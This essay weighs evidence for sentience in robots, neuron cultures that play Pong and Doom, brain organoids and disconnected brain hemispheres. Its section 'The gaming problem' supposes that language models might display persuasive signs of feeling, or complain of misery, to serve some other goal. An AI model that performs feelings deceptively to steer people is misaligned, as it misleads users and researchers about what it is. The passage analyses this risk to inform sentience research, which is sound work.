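Insects themselves provide better evidence than robots do that an insect could produce such behavior through a simpler mechanism. Adamo points out that a cockroach leg attached to a single cluster of about 1,000 neurons shows something like learned helplessness. Either those neurons can be depressed, or an insect can respond this way without feeling depressed. Like the headless insects that learn to hold up a leg, this case involves real insect neurons, so it leaves less doubt than a robot does about whether an insect could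 work that way.

### Why people think the robots feel nothing

These robots behave like animals in pain, so people who think the robots feel nothing must be relying on something other than behaviour. They often don't state what it is.

One reason to doubt that the robot feels pain is that engineers know how it works, and the mechanism is extremely simple. In the arm that Babayeva and colleagues built, a pressure reading is converted into a number, and the number into a set of joint angles. Birch says of a comparable robot that no credible theory of sentience would count such a mechanism as sufficient. The simplicity is stronger evidence than the absence of feeling from the engineers' explanation, since a complete account of the nerve signals that make a person flinch might also leave out feeling, and people do feel pain.

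Sharkey reports an argument by the philosopher Jilles Smids about a robot dog that acts as if it is in pain when someone hits it. Smids argues that the dog most likely acts this way because its designers programmed it to, and adds that it has no nerves or central nervous system. Sharkey puts even more weight on biology and argues that feeling requires a living body that maintains itself.

The reason for thinking a robot feels nothing affects what the robot can show about animals. If a robot feels nothing because it isn't alive and has no neurons, we can learn little from it about an insect, which is alive and has neurons. If it feels nothing because its mechanism is too simple, the comparison is useful only as far as the insect's mechanism is equally simple. In either case, researchers would have to examine the insect's internal mechanism. They would also have to examine the internal mechanisms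 of future robots with large artificial neural networks, because the engineers may not be able to tell how the network produces a flinch.

### Whether behaviour is enough for moral status

The philosopher John Danaher thinks what happens inside a robot doesn't matter ethically. According to his "ethical behaviourism", a robot can have significant moral status if it is "roughly performatively equivalent" to something that already has it. So if a robot consistently behaves like a dog, people should give it the same moral consideration as a dog. He considers it prejudice to require a biological body for moral status. In one of his examples, which Sharkey recounts, someone discovers that their loving spouse is an alien. Danaher argues it would be cruel to deny the spouse moral status for that reason.

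Sharkey replies that the theory would include too much and is vague about what counts as equivalent. Danaher doesn't make clear who would judge the robot's behaviour, in how many situations, or over what period. He also ignores how scientists study animals, which involves more than watching them. Braithwaite and Sneddon, for example, injected some trout with bee venom or vinegar, injected others with harmless salt water, and only handled the rest. The fish that received venom or vinegar behaved as if distressed, and stopped when given morphine. Mason and Lavery would not accept a weaker reaction under a painkiller as evidence of feeling, but the experiment does at least test an explanation of the behaviour, which hearing a robot dog yelp does not.

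The alien spouse example also helps Danaher less than it seems to. Nobody built the alien to seem loving, so its behaviour still needs an explanation, and love is a good one. Smids can already explain the robot dog's behaviour by its designers' intentions. Someone can therefore accept that the alien has feelings and deny that the robot does, without being prejudiced against unfamiliar bodies.

Sharkey is less convincing in claiming that no robot could ever feel. Sharkey argues that a living body produces and maintains its own organisation, while a robot depends on parts that others make, and that robots have no nervous system and so no conscious self to feel pain. This nearly assumes the conclusion, which is the mistake Lewes accused the reflex theorists of making. Perhaps only living things feel, but that claim needs support from a theory of what life contributes to experience.

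Even if Danaher is right about moral status, his view would not help determine whether a robot is in pain. People sometimes treat a robot well while believing that it feels nothing. The robot ethicist Kate Darling asked workshop participants to "torture and kill" Pleos, toy robot dinosaurs that squirm when held upside down. The participants refused, although they agreed that a Pleo was just an unfeeling machine.

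### The gaming problem

Birch describes how markers of sentience can stop working altogether when systems "game" them. A system games a marker if it shows the marker because people regard it as one, without having the capacity that the marker should reveal. Birch found something similar when trying to move a charity's money out of fossil fuels. Some funds used a list of criteria to exclude the worst companies, yet their main holdings still included large oil and gas companies, which had found ways to meet the criteria without giving up oil and gas.

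A robot can seem to be in pain even when its designers don't intend to deceive anyone. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes human pain expressions when a trainee doctor presses too hard, to teach doctors to use the right amount of force. A visitor who didn't know this might think that someone was torturing a sentient robot. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a person because pain usually causes it. The robot's expression isn't evidence of pain, because a program produces it in response to pressure and the designers copied it from people.

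With animals, researchers can make up for each marker's weakness by collecting many different ones. Birch thinks this works because animals have no information about what convinces people. If a system does have that information, its markers may occur together because they are persuasive, in which case a long list is no more reliable than a short one.

Language models are the most difficult case because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many believable descriptions of feelings. A model can produce a convincing account of pain whether or not it feels any, so Birch doesn't treat its fluency about feelings as evidence. If a model kept complaining of misery when asked for a soldering iron advertisement, Birch would still find this only weak evidence, since the complaints might serve some other goal. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing systems that have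 had no access to writing about consciousness, but a language model needs too much text for anyone to check it all. The models of late 2026 still learn from human writing, and they are much more capable than those Birch discussed in 2024. This makes the problem worse, because a more intelligent system can reproduce more of the markers. The problem also affects robots that never speak, if such a model controls them. Birch therefore recommends looking for evidence in how a model works inside.

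Some artificial systems don't have this problem. Birch would accept the usual markers at face value in a neuron-by-neuron computer copy of an animal's brain, because the copy would have no more information about human criteria than the animal does. Cully and colleagues' walking robot doesn't game the markers either, because its program selects gaits by speed and contains nothing about how people recognise pain. An argument that this robot doesn't feel pain has to be based on how its program works.

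## Cultured neurons that play video games

Nobody can read a dish of living neurons the way an engineer can read the walking robot's program. Since 2022, several groups have connected these neurons to simple video games and reported that they get better at playing. The reports raise the separate questions of whether the cells learned, whether they were pursuing a goal, and whether they felt anything. The title of the best-known paper answers yes to the first and third.

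### Growing neurons on a chip

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system developed by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and university researchers. Its cortical neurons came from two sources. The researchers dissected the cortex of mouse embryos, separated the cells and placed about 800,000 on each chip. They also took human stem cells that other laboratories had made from skin cells, turned them into cortical neurons and placed about a million on each chip.

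The chip has about 26,000 platinum electrodes on eight square millimetres, under a protein coating that helps the cells stick. The neurons grow branches and connect with one another in a thin layer. Mouse cultures fired in synchronised bursts after about two weeks, and human cultures after about ten, or sooner when the researchers used a faster genetic method. Software can record from up to 1,024 electrodes at once and send small electrical pulses back to the cells.

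In this one-player version of Pong, a ball bounces around a court and a paddle slides up and down along one wall. Eight electrodes signal the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode depends on the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate depends on how close the ball is to the paddle's wall. The rate rises linearly from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.

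Other electrodes record from two "motor" regions. Every 10 milliseconds the program counts how often the neurons there have fired. More firing in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down. Some cultures were more active on one side, so the program scaled the firing of both regions towards the same target. Apart from this scaling, the software between the cells and the paddle did not learn.

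When the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. When it misses, the culture gets four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage. After a pause, the ball sets off again in a random direction.

In a 2022 post, The NESS, an American sceptics' society, calls Pong "just a metaphor", because a computer could display the same signals in many other ways. This is a fair point about the display, but the cells' firing changes what stimulation comes next however the signals are displayed, and the cells could learn from that.

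### Whether the cultures learned

The main experiment consisted of 399 sessions, most of them about 20 minutes long. Mouse cultures supplied 101 and human cultures 138. The rest were controls:

- In 80 sessions the chip held only the liquid that cells grow in, and electrical noise moved the paddle.
- In 42, living cultures moved the paddle but received no signals about the game.
- In 38, a computer simulated the whole game and moved the paddle at random.

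The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the remaining fifteen. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. They also counted "aces", in which the paddle missed the ball without first hitting it, and long rallies of more than three hits. Only the living cultures that received the game's signals improved, and they improved on all three measures. In the later period, their average rallies were longer than those of every control group.

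For rally length, the test statistic *t* was 10.44 for the human cultures and 6.15 for the mouse cultures. Dividing a paired *t* by the square root of the number of sessions gives the average gain as a multiple of its standard deviation, which was about 0.9 for the human cultures and 0.6 for the mouse cultures. These sizeable effects show that the improvement was fairly consistent, but not that the cultures played well.

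The number of sessions also makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, because repeated sessions with one culture are not independent. The 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures and the 101 mouse sessions from 9. The human cultures also initially performed worse than the cell-free chips, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. The paper suggests that they may have been exploring at first, but they could equally have been reacting badly to the first few minutes of stimulation.

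The recording software can mistake a stimulation pulse for a neuron firing, and the team suspected that this was why some control chips had seemed to play in the pilot studies. They then made the program ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse. They also checked whether cultures did better simply because the paddle moved more. The paddle moved most in the random simulation, which did no better than the other controls.

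A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual signals after hits and misses. Others got silence instead of random pulses after a miss, and no special burst after a hit. A third group had no interruption after a miss, because the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle. All three groups received signals about the ball's position, but only the first improved significantly during a session. The silent group did slightly better than the third group.

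The study has no equivalent of Grau's yoked rats. A yoked culture would receive the same pulses at the same moments as a playing culture, regardless of its own firing. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed between their conditions, and they propose experiments with stimulation unconnected to the game. Until someone runs a yoked control, the amount of stimulation could explain part of the effect.

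The team also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session. Kagan and colleagues find this unsurprising, since cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. But DishBrain has so far not met Grau's requirement of a lasting effect, which the severed cord does meet. The cultures probably did adapt to the feedback within a session, but this is weaker evidence of learning than researchers have from the hind leg of a spinal rat.

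### Why a miss brings random noise

A trainer can reward a rat with food, but it isn't obvious what would reward a layer of cells. The team took its answer from the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. On this theory, any system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were keeping its surprise low. Surprise is a technical term here, and measures how improbable an input is according to the system's own model of the world:

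surprise = −log₂(probability of the input)

An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and an input with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Systems generally can't calculate their surprise directly, so according to the theory they instead reduce variational free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise. They can do this by changing their predictions to fit their inputs, or by acting so that their inputs fit their predictions.

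The culture can't learn to predict random pulses, so if the theory is right, it should come to fire in ways that prevent misses. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, compares the pulses to reaching for a can of drink that sometimes turns into a chicken and sometimes into a firework.

To test the theory, the researchers estimated how unpredictable the cultures' own firing was. They divided the chip into patches and calculated the entropy of each from the probability *p* that it fired in a short interval:

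entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A patch that fires half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and one that fires a tenth of the time has about 0.47. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses, as the team had predicted. But random pulses would probably make any excitable network fire less regularly, so the rise only weakly supports this theory in particular. When the researchers adjusted for the amount of firing, silence after a miss raised entropy even more than the random pulses did, yet it produced less learning. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

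It also offers a more ordinary explanation. Rapid, regular stimulation is known to strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit may stabilise the pattern of activity that just moved the paddle correctly, while random pulses may break up the pattern that led to a miss. On this account, the cells need no model of the game. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because the pulses after a miss were stronger and less predictable than the burst after a hit, and lasted forty times longer.

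### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues took their definition of sentience, adaptive responsiveness to sensory impressions, from earlier work by Friston. They used the word in the title and wrote in the conclusion that the neurons "display intelligent and sentient behavior". The news agency AFP repeated the phrase in a report carried by Medical Xpress (2022), where readers would naturally take it in its everyday sense. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022), which supplies journalists with scientific comment, liked the research but called the neurons' behavior "simple" circuit responses.

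In March 2023 *Neuron*, which had published the paper, printed a letter from Fuat Balci and 29 co-signatories, most of them neuroscientists. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed et al., 2023) set out to explain why the reaction among scientists had been widely negative despite the paper's good press. The signatories objected that the paper used unsupported terms, oversold its results and left out relevant earlier work. They worried that misunderstandings about the cells would fuel ethical debates.

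The complaint about earlier work has some merit. The paper describes itself as the first to establish goal-directed behaviour in cultured neurons, but it cites a 2008 article by Bakkum, Chao and Potter whose title describes a cortical network in a "goal-directed learning task".

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a "deflationary" sense. They said it was a technical term, like others in the literature on the free energy principle, where "beliefs" are probability distributions and "surprise" is a quantity of information. They denied seeking a media buzz and said they had briefed science reporters carefully. They agreed that ethical debates should not rest on misunderstandings, and suggested that future papers include glossaries and that the field work towards standard definitions.

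The reply makes it clear that the team was not claiming to have found felt experience, but its defence of the word they chose is weaker. Physicists can use "work" in a technical sense because people don't read papers on engines to learn about employment. But people do read papers on living human neurons to find out whether the neurons feel, and those who see only the headline won't see a glossary.

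Kagan himself has since rejected a more literal reading. In *Scientific American* he warns against saying that the cells "like" playing, which he compares to asking whether a computer likes the reward function in its learning program. He calls the culture a system, less complex than an insect. Kagan and some of his co-authors own shares in Cortical Labs, so they have an interest in making the technology sound impressive, but here he plays the achievement down.

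### A gel that got better at Pong

Two years after DishBrain, a University of Reading group did a similar experiment without cells. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected the game to a disc of polyacrylamide, a soft, water-filled plastic containing charged particles called ions. An electric field pulls the ions towards it fairly quickly, but they take much longer to spread out again when it is switched off, so the gel keeps a trace of where the field has been.

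In a first test, the researchers measured the current through one spot, which rises as ions collect there. While they applied a strong field, the current climbed from 2 to 2.4 milliamps. It dropped when they removed the field, but immediately returned to the level it had reached when they reapplied it.

They divided the Pong court into six areas and matched each to a pair of electrodes. When the ball entered an area, its electrodes applied a field to the corresponding part of the gel. Three sensors measured the current at the top, middle and bottom of the gel. The software fitted a curve through the three readings and put the paddle where the curve was highest, which was probably where the ions were most concentrated.

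Across 21 runs, the average rally grew by 19 per cent, from 4.3 hits to a peak of 5.1 after about 29 minutes. The paddle's hit rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent when the ball arrived in the middle third of the wall, and from 79 to 87 per cent when it arrived in the bottom third. The paddle hardly ever missed at the top, probably because of a flaw in the apparatus. After about 33 minutes, the current began to break down the gel.

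Strong and colleagues then matched areas of the court to the wrong electrodes or disconnected the stimulation. In both cases, rally lengths did not change significantly over time. In a simulation that mixed up the sensor readings, play got worse. One would expect this if the gel stored accurate information about the ball and the software misread it.

The layout helped the gel a good deal, because a ball near the top attracts ions to the top and the software sends the paddle to wherever the ions are. Some tracking is therefore built in, and the gel did better than its controls from the start. DishBrain's designers had tried to avoid such a direct route from signal to movement. The gel received no reward for hits or punishment for misses. It improved because its ions gradually settled into a distribution that reflected the ball's movements. In the terms used for animals, that is closer to the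 build-up of a trace than to instrumental learning.

The researchers see a parallel with Friston's theory because the ions move in a way that lowers free energy. But they calculate physical free energy, which depends on electric fields and concentrations, while Friston's free energy is a statistical measure of how well a model fits its inputs. The gel's behavior is not evidence that anything in it predicts the ball.

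In Physics World, Vincent Strong describes the gel as a much simpler system that can perform similar tasks to networks of neurons. His comparison is fair for the results, but not for how the two systems achieve them. The gel experiment shows that a closed loop, longer rallies and failure under scrambled feedback can all occur without neurons. The gel also responds adaptively to its inputs, so anyone who uses the DishBrain definition of sentience has to explain why the gel doesn't qualify.

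### Doom, and who does the learning

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots demons. The neurons grew on the CL1, a chip with its own life support that the company sells as a biological computer. Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience in biological computing, wrote the software in about a week, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'*. The neurons' character did better than one that fired at random, but it died often.

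*Doom* is too complicated to present on eight electrodes by a fixed rule, so Cole used two programs that learn. An encoder turns the picture on the screen into a pattern of stimulation, and a decoder turns the neurons' firing into actions such as moving or shooting. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains both programs by adjusting them according to the rewards they earn. Any improvement in the character's play could therefore come from the encoder, the cells, the decoder or any combination of them.

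In *doom-neuron*, the code and notes behind the demonstration, Cole warns that an optional, more complex decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", the part of a game-playing program that chooses the actions. The decoder would then be learning to play by itself. Cole suspects that this happened because the simulator used for testing produced random firing. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, takes the warning to be about the system in general, but the video used a simpler decoder. That decoder also learns, however, so Buntz's wider doubt about whether the neurons or the decoder is playing remains reasonable.

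In the notes, Cole proposes to settle the matter by ablation, disabling one part of a system to see what it contributes. The program replaces the neurons' spike counts with zeros or random numbers while everything else keeps running. Cole reports that learning then stops completely, and concludes that the cells do the learning. A guide to the code on Mintlify lists the results expected in each condition, such as flat rewards and almost no kills, but these are not measurements.

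Even if the results are exactly as Cole describes, they show less than he concludes. The simple decoder gives each action a score by multiplying the spike count from each group of electrodes by a learned weight and adding up the results:

score = (weight 1 × spikes 1) + (weight 2 × spikes 2) + …

If every spike count is zero, every score is zero whatever the weights are, so the decoder cannot learn. Random counts are only slightly better, because they contain no information about the screen. The decoder might learn to favour shooting in general, but not to shoot when a demon appears.

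So the ablations test whether information passes through the cells, not whether the cells change. If a bundle of wires replaced the neurons, the encoder could learn to send a pulse down the third wire when a demon is on the left, and the decoder could learn to turn left whenever a pulse arrives on that wire. The character would improve without the wires learning anything, and the improvement would still vanish if zeros replaced the signals.

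Cole also reports better evidence, which is that rewards kept rising after he froze the encoder. The encoder therefore can't have been the only source of improvement, but the decoder could still have been learning. A more decisive test would freeze both and see whether play still improves. Researchers could also give the culture a drug that blocks changes in its connections, as AP5 does in the spinal cord, as long as the drug leaves ordinary firing intact.

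According to *Scientific American*, the neurons and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone. This would be impressive if the algorithm alone had full access to the screen, but if "alone" means the same program with its spikes replaced, the comparison adds nothing to the ablations. The neurons might also help without learning. Strong and colleagues describe a technique called reservoir computing, in which a physical medium with complicated behaviour transforms a signal and software learns to read the result. Engineers have used ripples in water this way to analyse images. Cole points out that neurons, unlike a simple relay, have internal states that depend on what happened before, but this is also true of water in a tank.

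Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs told AFP that by the end of May 2026 the character had begun to target enemies more regularly. The same report, Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026), says the cells could not yet produce consistent, programmable results. The demonstration is good evidence that signals can pass usefully between a game and living neurons. It is much weaker evidence than DishBrain that the neurons themselves learned, although the game looks more impressive.

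### Organoids that balance a pole

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a better-controlled experiment in February 2026. They connected brain organoids, three-dimensional tissues grown from mouse stem cells, to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The cart has to keep moving left or right to stop the pole from falling. ScienceAlert compares the task to balancing a ruler upright on an open hand, where small errors quickly grow.

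Here too, software does some of the learning, but in a different part of the setup. According to UC Santa Cruz (2026), a reinforcement learning algorithm selects which neurons in the organoid receive a training signal. Ash Robbins, one of the researchers, describes it as an artificial coach that tells the organoid when it is doing something wrong and suggests a small change.

The team set a minimum time the pole had to stay up, to separate real improvement from luck. Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* reports that coached organoids kept it up for at least 20 seconds nearly half the time. Organoids that received random training signals, or none, did so less than 5 per cent of the time. *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Learned to Balance a Pole* (2026) gives the win rates as 46 per cent with coaching and 4.5 per cent before it.

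The group with random signals makes this experiment stronger than the *Doom* demonstration. Those organoids also received stimulation, but it didn't depend on their performance. Stimulation alone therefore can't explain the result, so the choice of signals must matter. The comparison is similar to the one between master and yoked rats, except that the random signals need not match the coached ones in number or place.

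It is still uncertain how much the tissue itself contributed to the success. The coach tries out signals and keeps the ones that work, so part of the success comes from its search for effective ways to stimulate the organoid. The organoids played for 15 minutes, then rested for 45, after which they needed training again. That pattern is as consistent with a brief change in the tissue as with learning in a fuller sense. David Haussler, another member of the team, thinks that longer memory probably requires signals that the organoids lack, such as those of the brain's dopamine reward system.

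### Goals and feelings

Kagan and colleagues call DishBrain's behaviour goal-directed, but they add in their closing sentence that the goal is "externally defined". The experimenters decided that a hit was a success. If the free energy account is right, a culture that received the noise for hits and the regular burst for misses would learn to miss the ball. Testing this would show whether the feedback drives the change or the layout happens to favour hitting.

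Although an animal trainer also decides what counts as success, a hungry rat needs food before the experiment starts and will learn many different things to get it. The cultures have shown one kind of adjustment to one kind of feedback. Feedback moves their performance towards a standard, as it does in the gait search of Cully's walking robot. "Goal-directed" is accurate if it only means this, but there is no evidence that the cells represent a hit or want one.

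In one respect, DishBrain comes closer than the spinal rat to operant learning in the strict sense. A shock already makes the rat's leg bend, whereas no pulse from the game directly produces the right paddle movement, and the experimenters chose arbitrarily which region would move the paddle up. But Mason and Lavery would probably still call this learning instrumental, because the neurons fired in both regions before training and the feedback changed only when and how much they fired, much as training directs a pigeon's existing tendency to peck. They had found no convincing case of strict operant learning in subjects presumed unconscious, and it does not yet seem justified to treat DishBrain as the first, or as a reason to wonder whether the culture is conscious.

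None of the controls in these experiments tested for feeling. The random pulses after a miss are a punishment only in the sense that firing patterns followed by them become less common, and the rally lengths would be the same whether or not the pulses hurt. The polyacrylamide gel also produced longer rallies, and hardly anyone thinks it might have experiences, though some people seriously wonder whether living human neurons do. The gel improved by a different and simpler route, so it doesn't prove that the neurons' way of improving can happen without experience. It does mean that longer rallies alone are very weak evidence of experience.

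People who worry about DishBrain usually do so because it contains human neurons, which is a sensible place to start. The resting cultures contained the same neurons, in the same single layer, with the same kinds of connections. So if the cells themselves are the reason for concern, a culture that has never received a signal from the game deserves nearly as much concern as one that has just improved at Pong.

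## Brain organoids and other isolated brain tissue

If living human neurons are a reason for concern regardless of what they do, brain organoids are a stronger reason than flat cultures, because organoid cells form some of the structure of a developing brain. Most organoids show no behaviour, so any evidence for or against experience has to come from the tissue and its activity.

Human brain tissue is clearly not enough by itself for subjective experience. A person's cortex has the same cells in dreamless sleep as when the person is awake. Birch adds that doctors declare patients dead once the brainstem has irreversibly stopped working, however much cortex they still have. Birch also points out that neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for many years without anyone suggesting that the samples might feel. To have experiences, an organoid would need something that these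 samples lack.

### How an organoid grows

Researchers grow organoids from stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of cell. To make a guided organoid, they add chemical signals that steer the cells towards one region of the brain, such as the cortex. Unguided organoids develop several regions on their own, but haphazardly. Croxford and Bayne (2024) write in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that the same region may form twice while another never appears. Researchers can also fuse organoids into an "assembloid", for example by joining brain tissue to a retina or a piece of spinal cord.

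For *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network* (2019), Trujillo, Gao and colleagues grew guided cortical organoids for ten months. After one month, more than 70 per cent of the cells were progenitors, which had yet to become neurons or supporting cells. The organoids then formed concentric layers, with the kinds of neurons found in the deep and upper layers of the cortex. Most of the early neurons were excitatory, meaning they make other cells fire more. Inhibitory neurons appeared mainly after six months and eventually made up about 15 per cent of all neurons. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* reports that the gene activity of cortical organoids after only two and a half months resembled that of a fetal brain 19 to 24 weeks after conception.

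The largest organoids are about the size of the nail on a little finger. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that these have tens of millions of neurons, compared with 86 billion in an adult human brain. Birch considers size a poor reason to dismiss the possibility that organoids feel something, since a bee has only about a million neurons and may well have feelings.

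The features organoids lack are a better reason to doubt that they have subjective experience. Most have no working blood vessels, which limits their growth. A cortical organoid has no body or senses, and no brainstem to switch it between sleep and waking. But this isolation may not last. Birch describes organoids that grew optic vesicles, the beginnings of eyes, and others whose nerve fibres grew into a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract.

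### Rhythms like those of premature infants

Trujillo and colleagues recorded their organoids' electrical activity every week. At two months, the neurons fired together in a short burst about every 20 seconds and were otherwise mostly silent. From four months, a second peak followed the first within half a second, and by six months each burst contained a rhythm of two or three peaks a second. The bursts also became less regular, and at ten months the intervals between them were close to random.

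This rhythm depended on signals passing between neurons. The bursts stopped when the researchers blocked glutamate receptors with two drugs, one of which, AP5, also prevents spinal rats from learning. When they blocked inhibition instead, each burst kept its first peak but lost the later ones. Round clusters of neurons that lacked the organoids' structure never developed the rhythm.

The brains of premature infants also alternate between silence and strong bursts. The team trained a program to estimate infants' ages from recordings of their brain activity, and gave it recordings from organoids. As Birch explains, the program estimated the ages of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance, with a moderate correlation between estimated and real age.

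The program was trained to estimate age, not to tell organoids from infants, although UC San Diego headlined its press release "Machine Learning Algorithm Can't Distinguish These Lab Mini Brains from Preemie Babies." A formula that estimates children's ages from their heights would also put young trees in roughly the right order, because trees grow taller too. Comparing organoids with infant brains is less arbitrary, since both contain developing human cortex, but the two could still differ greatly.

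The result is good evidence that some of the brain's early activity can develop without a body or senses, which is what Trujillo's group wanted to know, but it is weak evidence of experience. Croxford and Bayne point out that the infants' bursts may only prepare the brain for later abilities, and nobody knows when a fetus or a premature infant begins to feel. The philosophers Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed that organoids need no extra regulation until they resemble a fetal brain at 20 weeks. Birch replies that other researchers consider feeling possible from 12 weeks, and that such uncertain estimates can't guide research on organoids. Despite the uncertainty, he calls the Trujillo result a wake-up call. A 2026 review, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, describes such organoid rhythms as immature and simplified compared with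 the activity of developed brain circuits.

### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* whether tissue could have experiences while completely cut off from the body and the world. They call such a case an "island of awareness". Nothing outside would shape its experiences, and it could not express them through movement. Learning tests would be useless because experimenters could neither give it a sensory stimulus nor see a response.

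Isolated brain tissue includes organoids, brains kept alive outside the body, and cerebral hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected. CIFAR's *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020) cites a pig's brain that made headlines in 2019 as an example of a brain kept alive outside the body. Of the three, disconnected hemispheres are the closest case to ordinary human consciousness.

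In a hemispherotomy, a surgeon treats severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between the damaged hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain. The disconnected cortex stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. The patient remains conscious and can usually talk, but the patient's reports come from the connected hemisphere, so they don't show whether the disconnected cortex feels anything. Lewes made the same point about patients with spinal injuries, though the disconnected cortex is much more likely to feel something than the lower spinal cord.

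Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined recordings from ten awake children, taken within a year before surgery and again between about seven months and three years after it. In seven children the surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere, and in the other three it disconnected a large part of one. After surgery, slow waves of fewer than two cycles a second became prominent in the disconnected cortex, while the other hemisphere showed no significant change.

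The researchers also measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls as its frequency rises:

power ≈ constant × frequency^exponent

Doubling the frequency halves the power if the exponent is −1 and quarters it if the exponent is −2, so a more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates more. In people, the exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and it did so in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Judged against recordings of 44 healthy children during a nap, the disconnected cortex had values typical of deep sleep, while the connected hemisphere had values close to those of waking.

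The disconnected cortex's activity differed from normal sleep. Its slow waves were weaker and longer, and it lacked spindles, brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the pattern fits absent or reduced awareness. According to a survey they cite, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep report no experience only about 70 per cent of the time, so deep sleep doesn't rule experience out. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area that is more active than the rest.

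Brain scans have given more ambiguous results. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports on two children. A computer program classified the activity in their isolated hemispheres as closest to that of minimally conscious patients. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) examines the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. In the eight isolated hemispheres that could be analysed, activity in these regions still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people, but the usual opposition between the network and other areas was weaker.

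Bauer and colleagues call activity in this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues note that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences, so even the claim that it is necessary is doubtful. They add that the network can survive in coma and deep sleep, although Bauer's group cites other studies in which it broke down as people lost consciousness. The scans therefore provide little evidence either way, and the slow waves are better evidence.

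This also makes experience in a cortical organoid seem less likely. An isolated hemisphere is far larger than an organoid and developed inside a conscious child, yet without signals from lower in the brain it falls into something like deep sleep. Slices and slabs of animal cortex do the same. Small slabs can also stay silent for long periods between bursts, so the activity of Trujillo's organoids may resemble activity in isolated cortex generally as much as it resembles a premature infant's brain activity.

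### The perturbational complexity index

Researchers can also probe a brain without relying on its senses or movements. The perturbational complexity index, which Marcello Massimini and colleagues developed, measures how complicated the brain's response to a pulse is:

1. A researcher holds a magnetic coil to the head and sends a brief pulse into the cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response.
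3. Software works out where and when the response clearly exceeded the usual background activity. It writes the result as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment.
4. A compression algorithm, of the kind that shrinks computer files, measures how short a description of the grid can be. The less the grid can be compressed, the higher the index.

For example, the row 01010101 can be written as "01" four times, while 01101000 has no such repeating pattern. A response that stays near the pulse fills most of the grid with zeros, and one that is the same all over the cortex repeats a single row many times, so both compress well. A response scores highly only if it spreads widely and differs from place to place. The idea is that a conscious brain combines many specialised parts, so a pulse should affect all of them, but in different ways.

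The index does not measure experience directly. Researchers calibrated it on people whose state they could judge in other ways, mainly from speech and behaviour, and then used it on patients who could not respond. Croxford and Bayne say that, across a wide range of conditions, it agrees well with ordinary judgements about who is conscious.

An organoid offers no such check. Perturbational complexity could be measured in one with adapted equipment, since one group has already measured it in cultured cortical cells. The harder problem, as Croxford and Bayne point out, is that nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in tissue so unlike a human brain. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, also question whether such measures can be carried over from people and animals to islands of awareness. Nobody knows how often organoids with or without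 experience would score highly, so a high score would show little more than that the response is complicated.

The index would be more informative in an isolated hemisphere, where researchers could compare the result with the patient's other hemisphere. Colombo's and Bauer's groups both recommend trying this. A high score would be a serious reason to reconsider what the slow waves imply, although the hemisphere still could not report whether it had experiences.

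### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people choose precautions. An organoid would qualify if it grew or connected itself to a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count.

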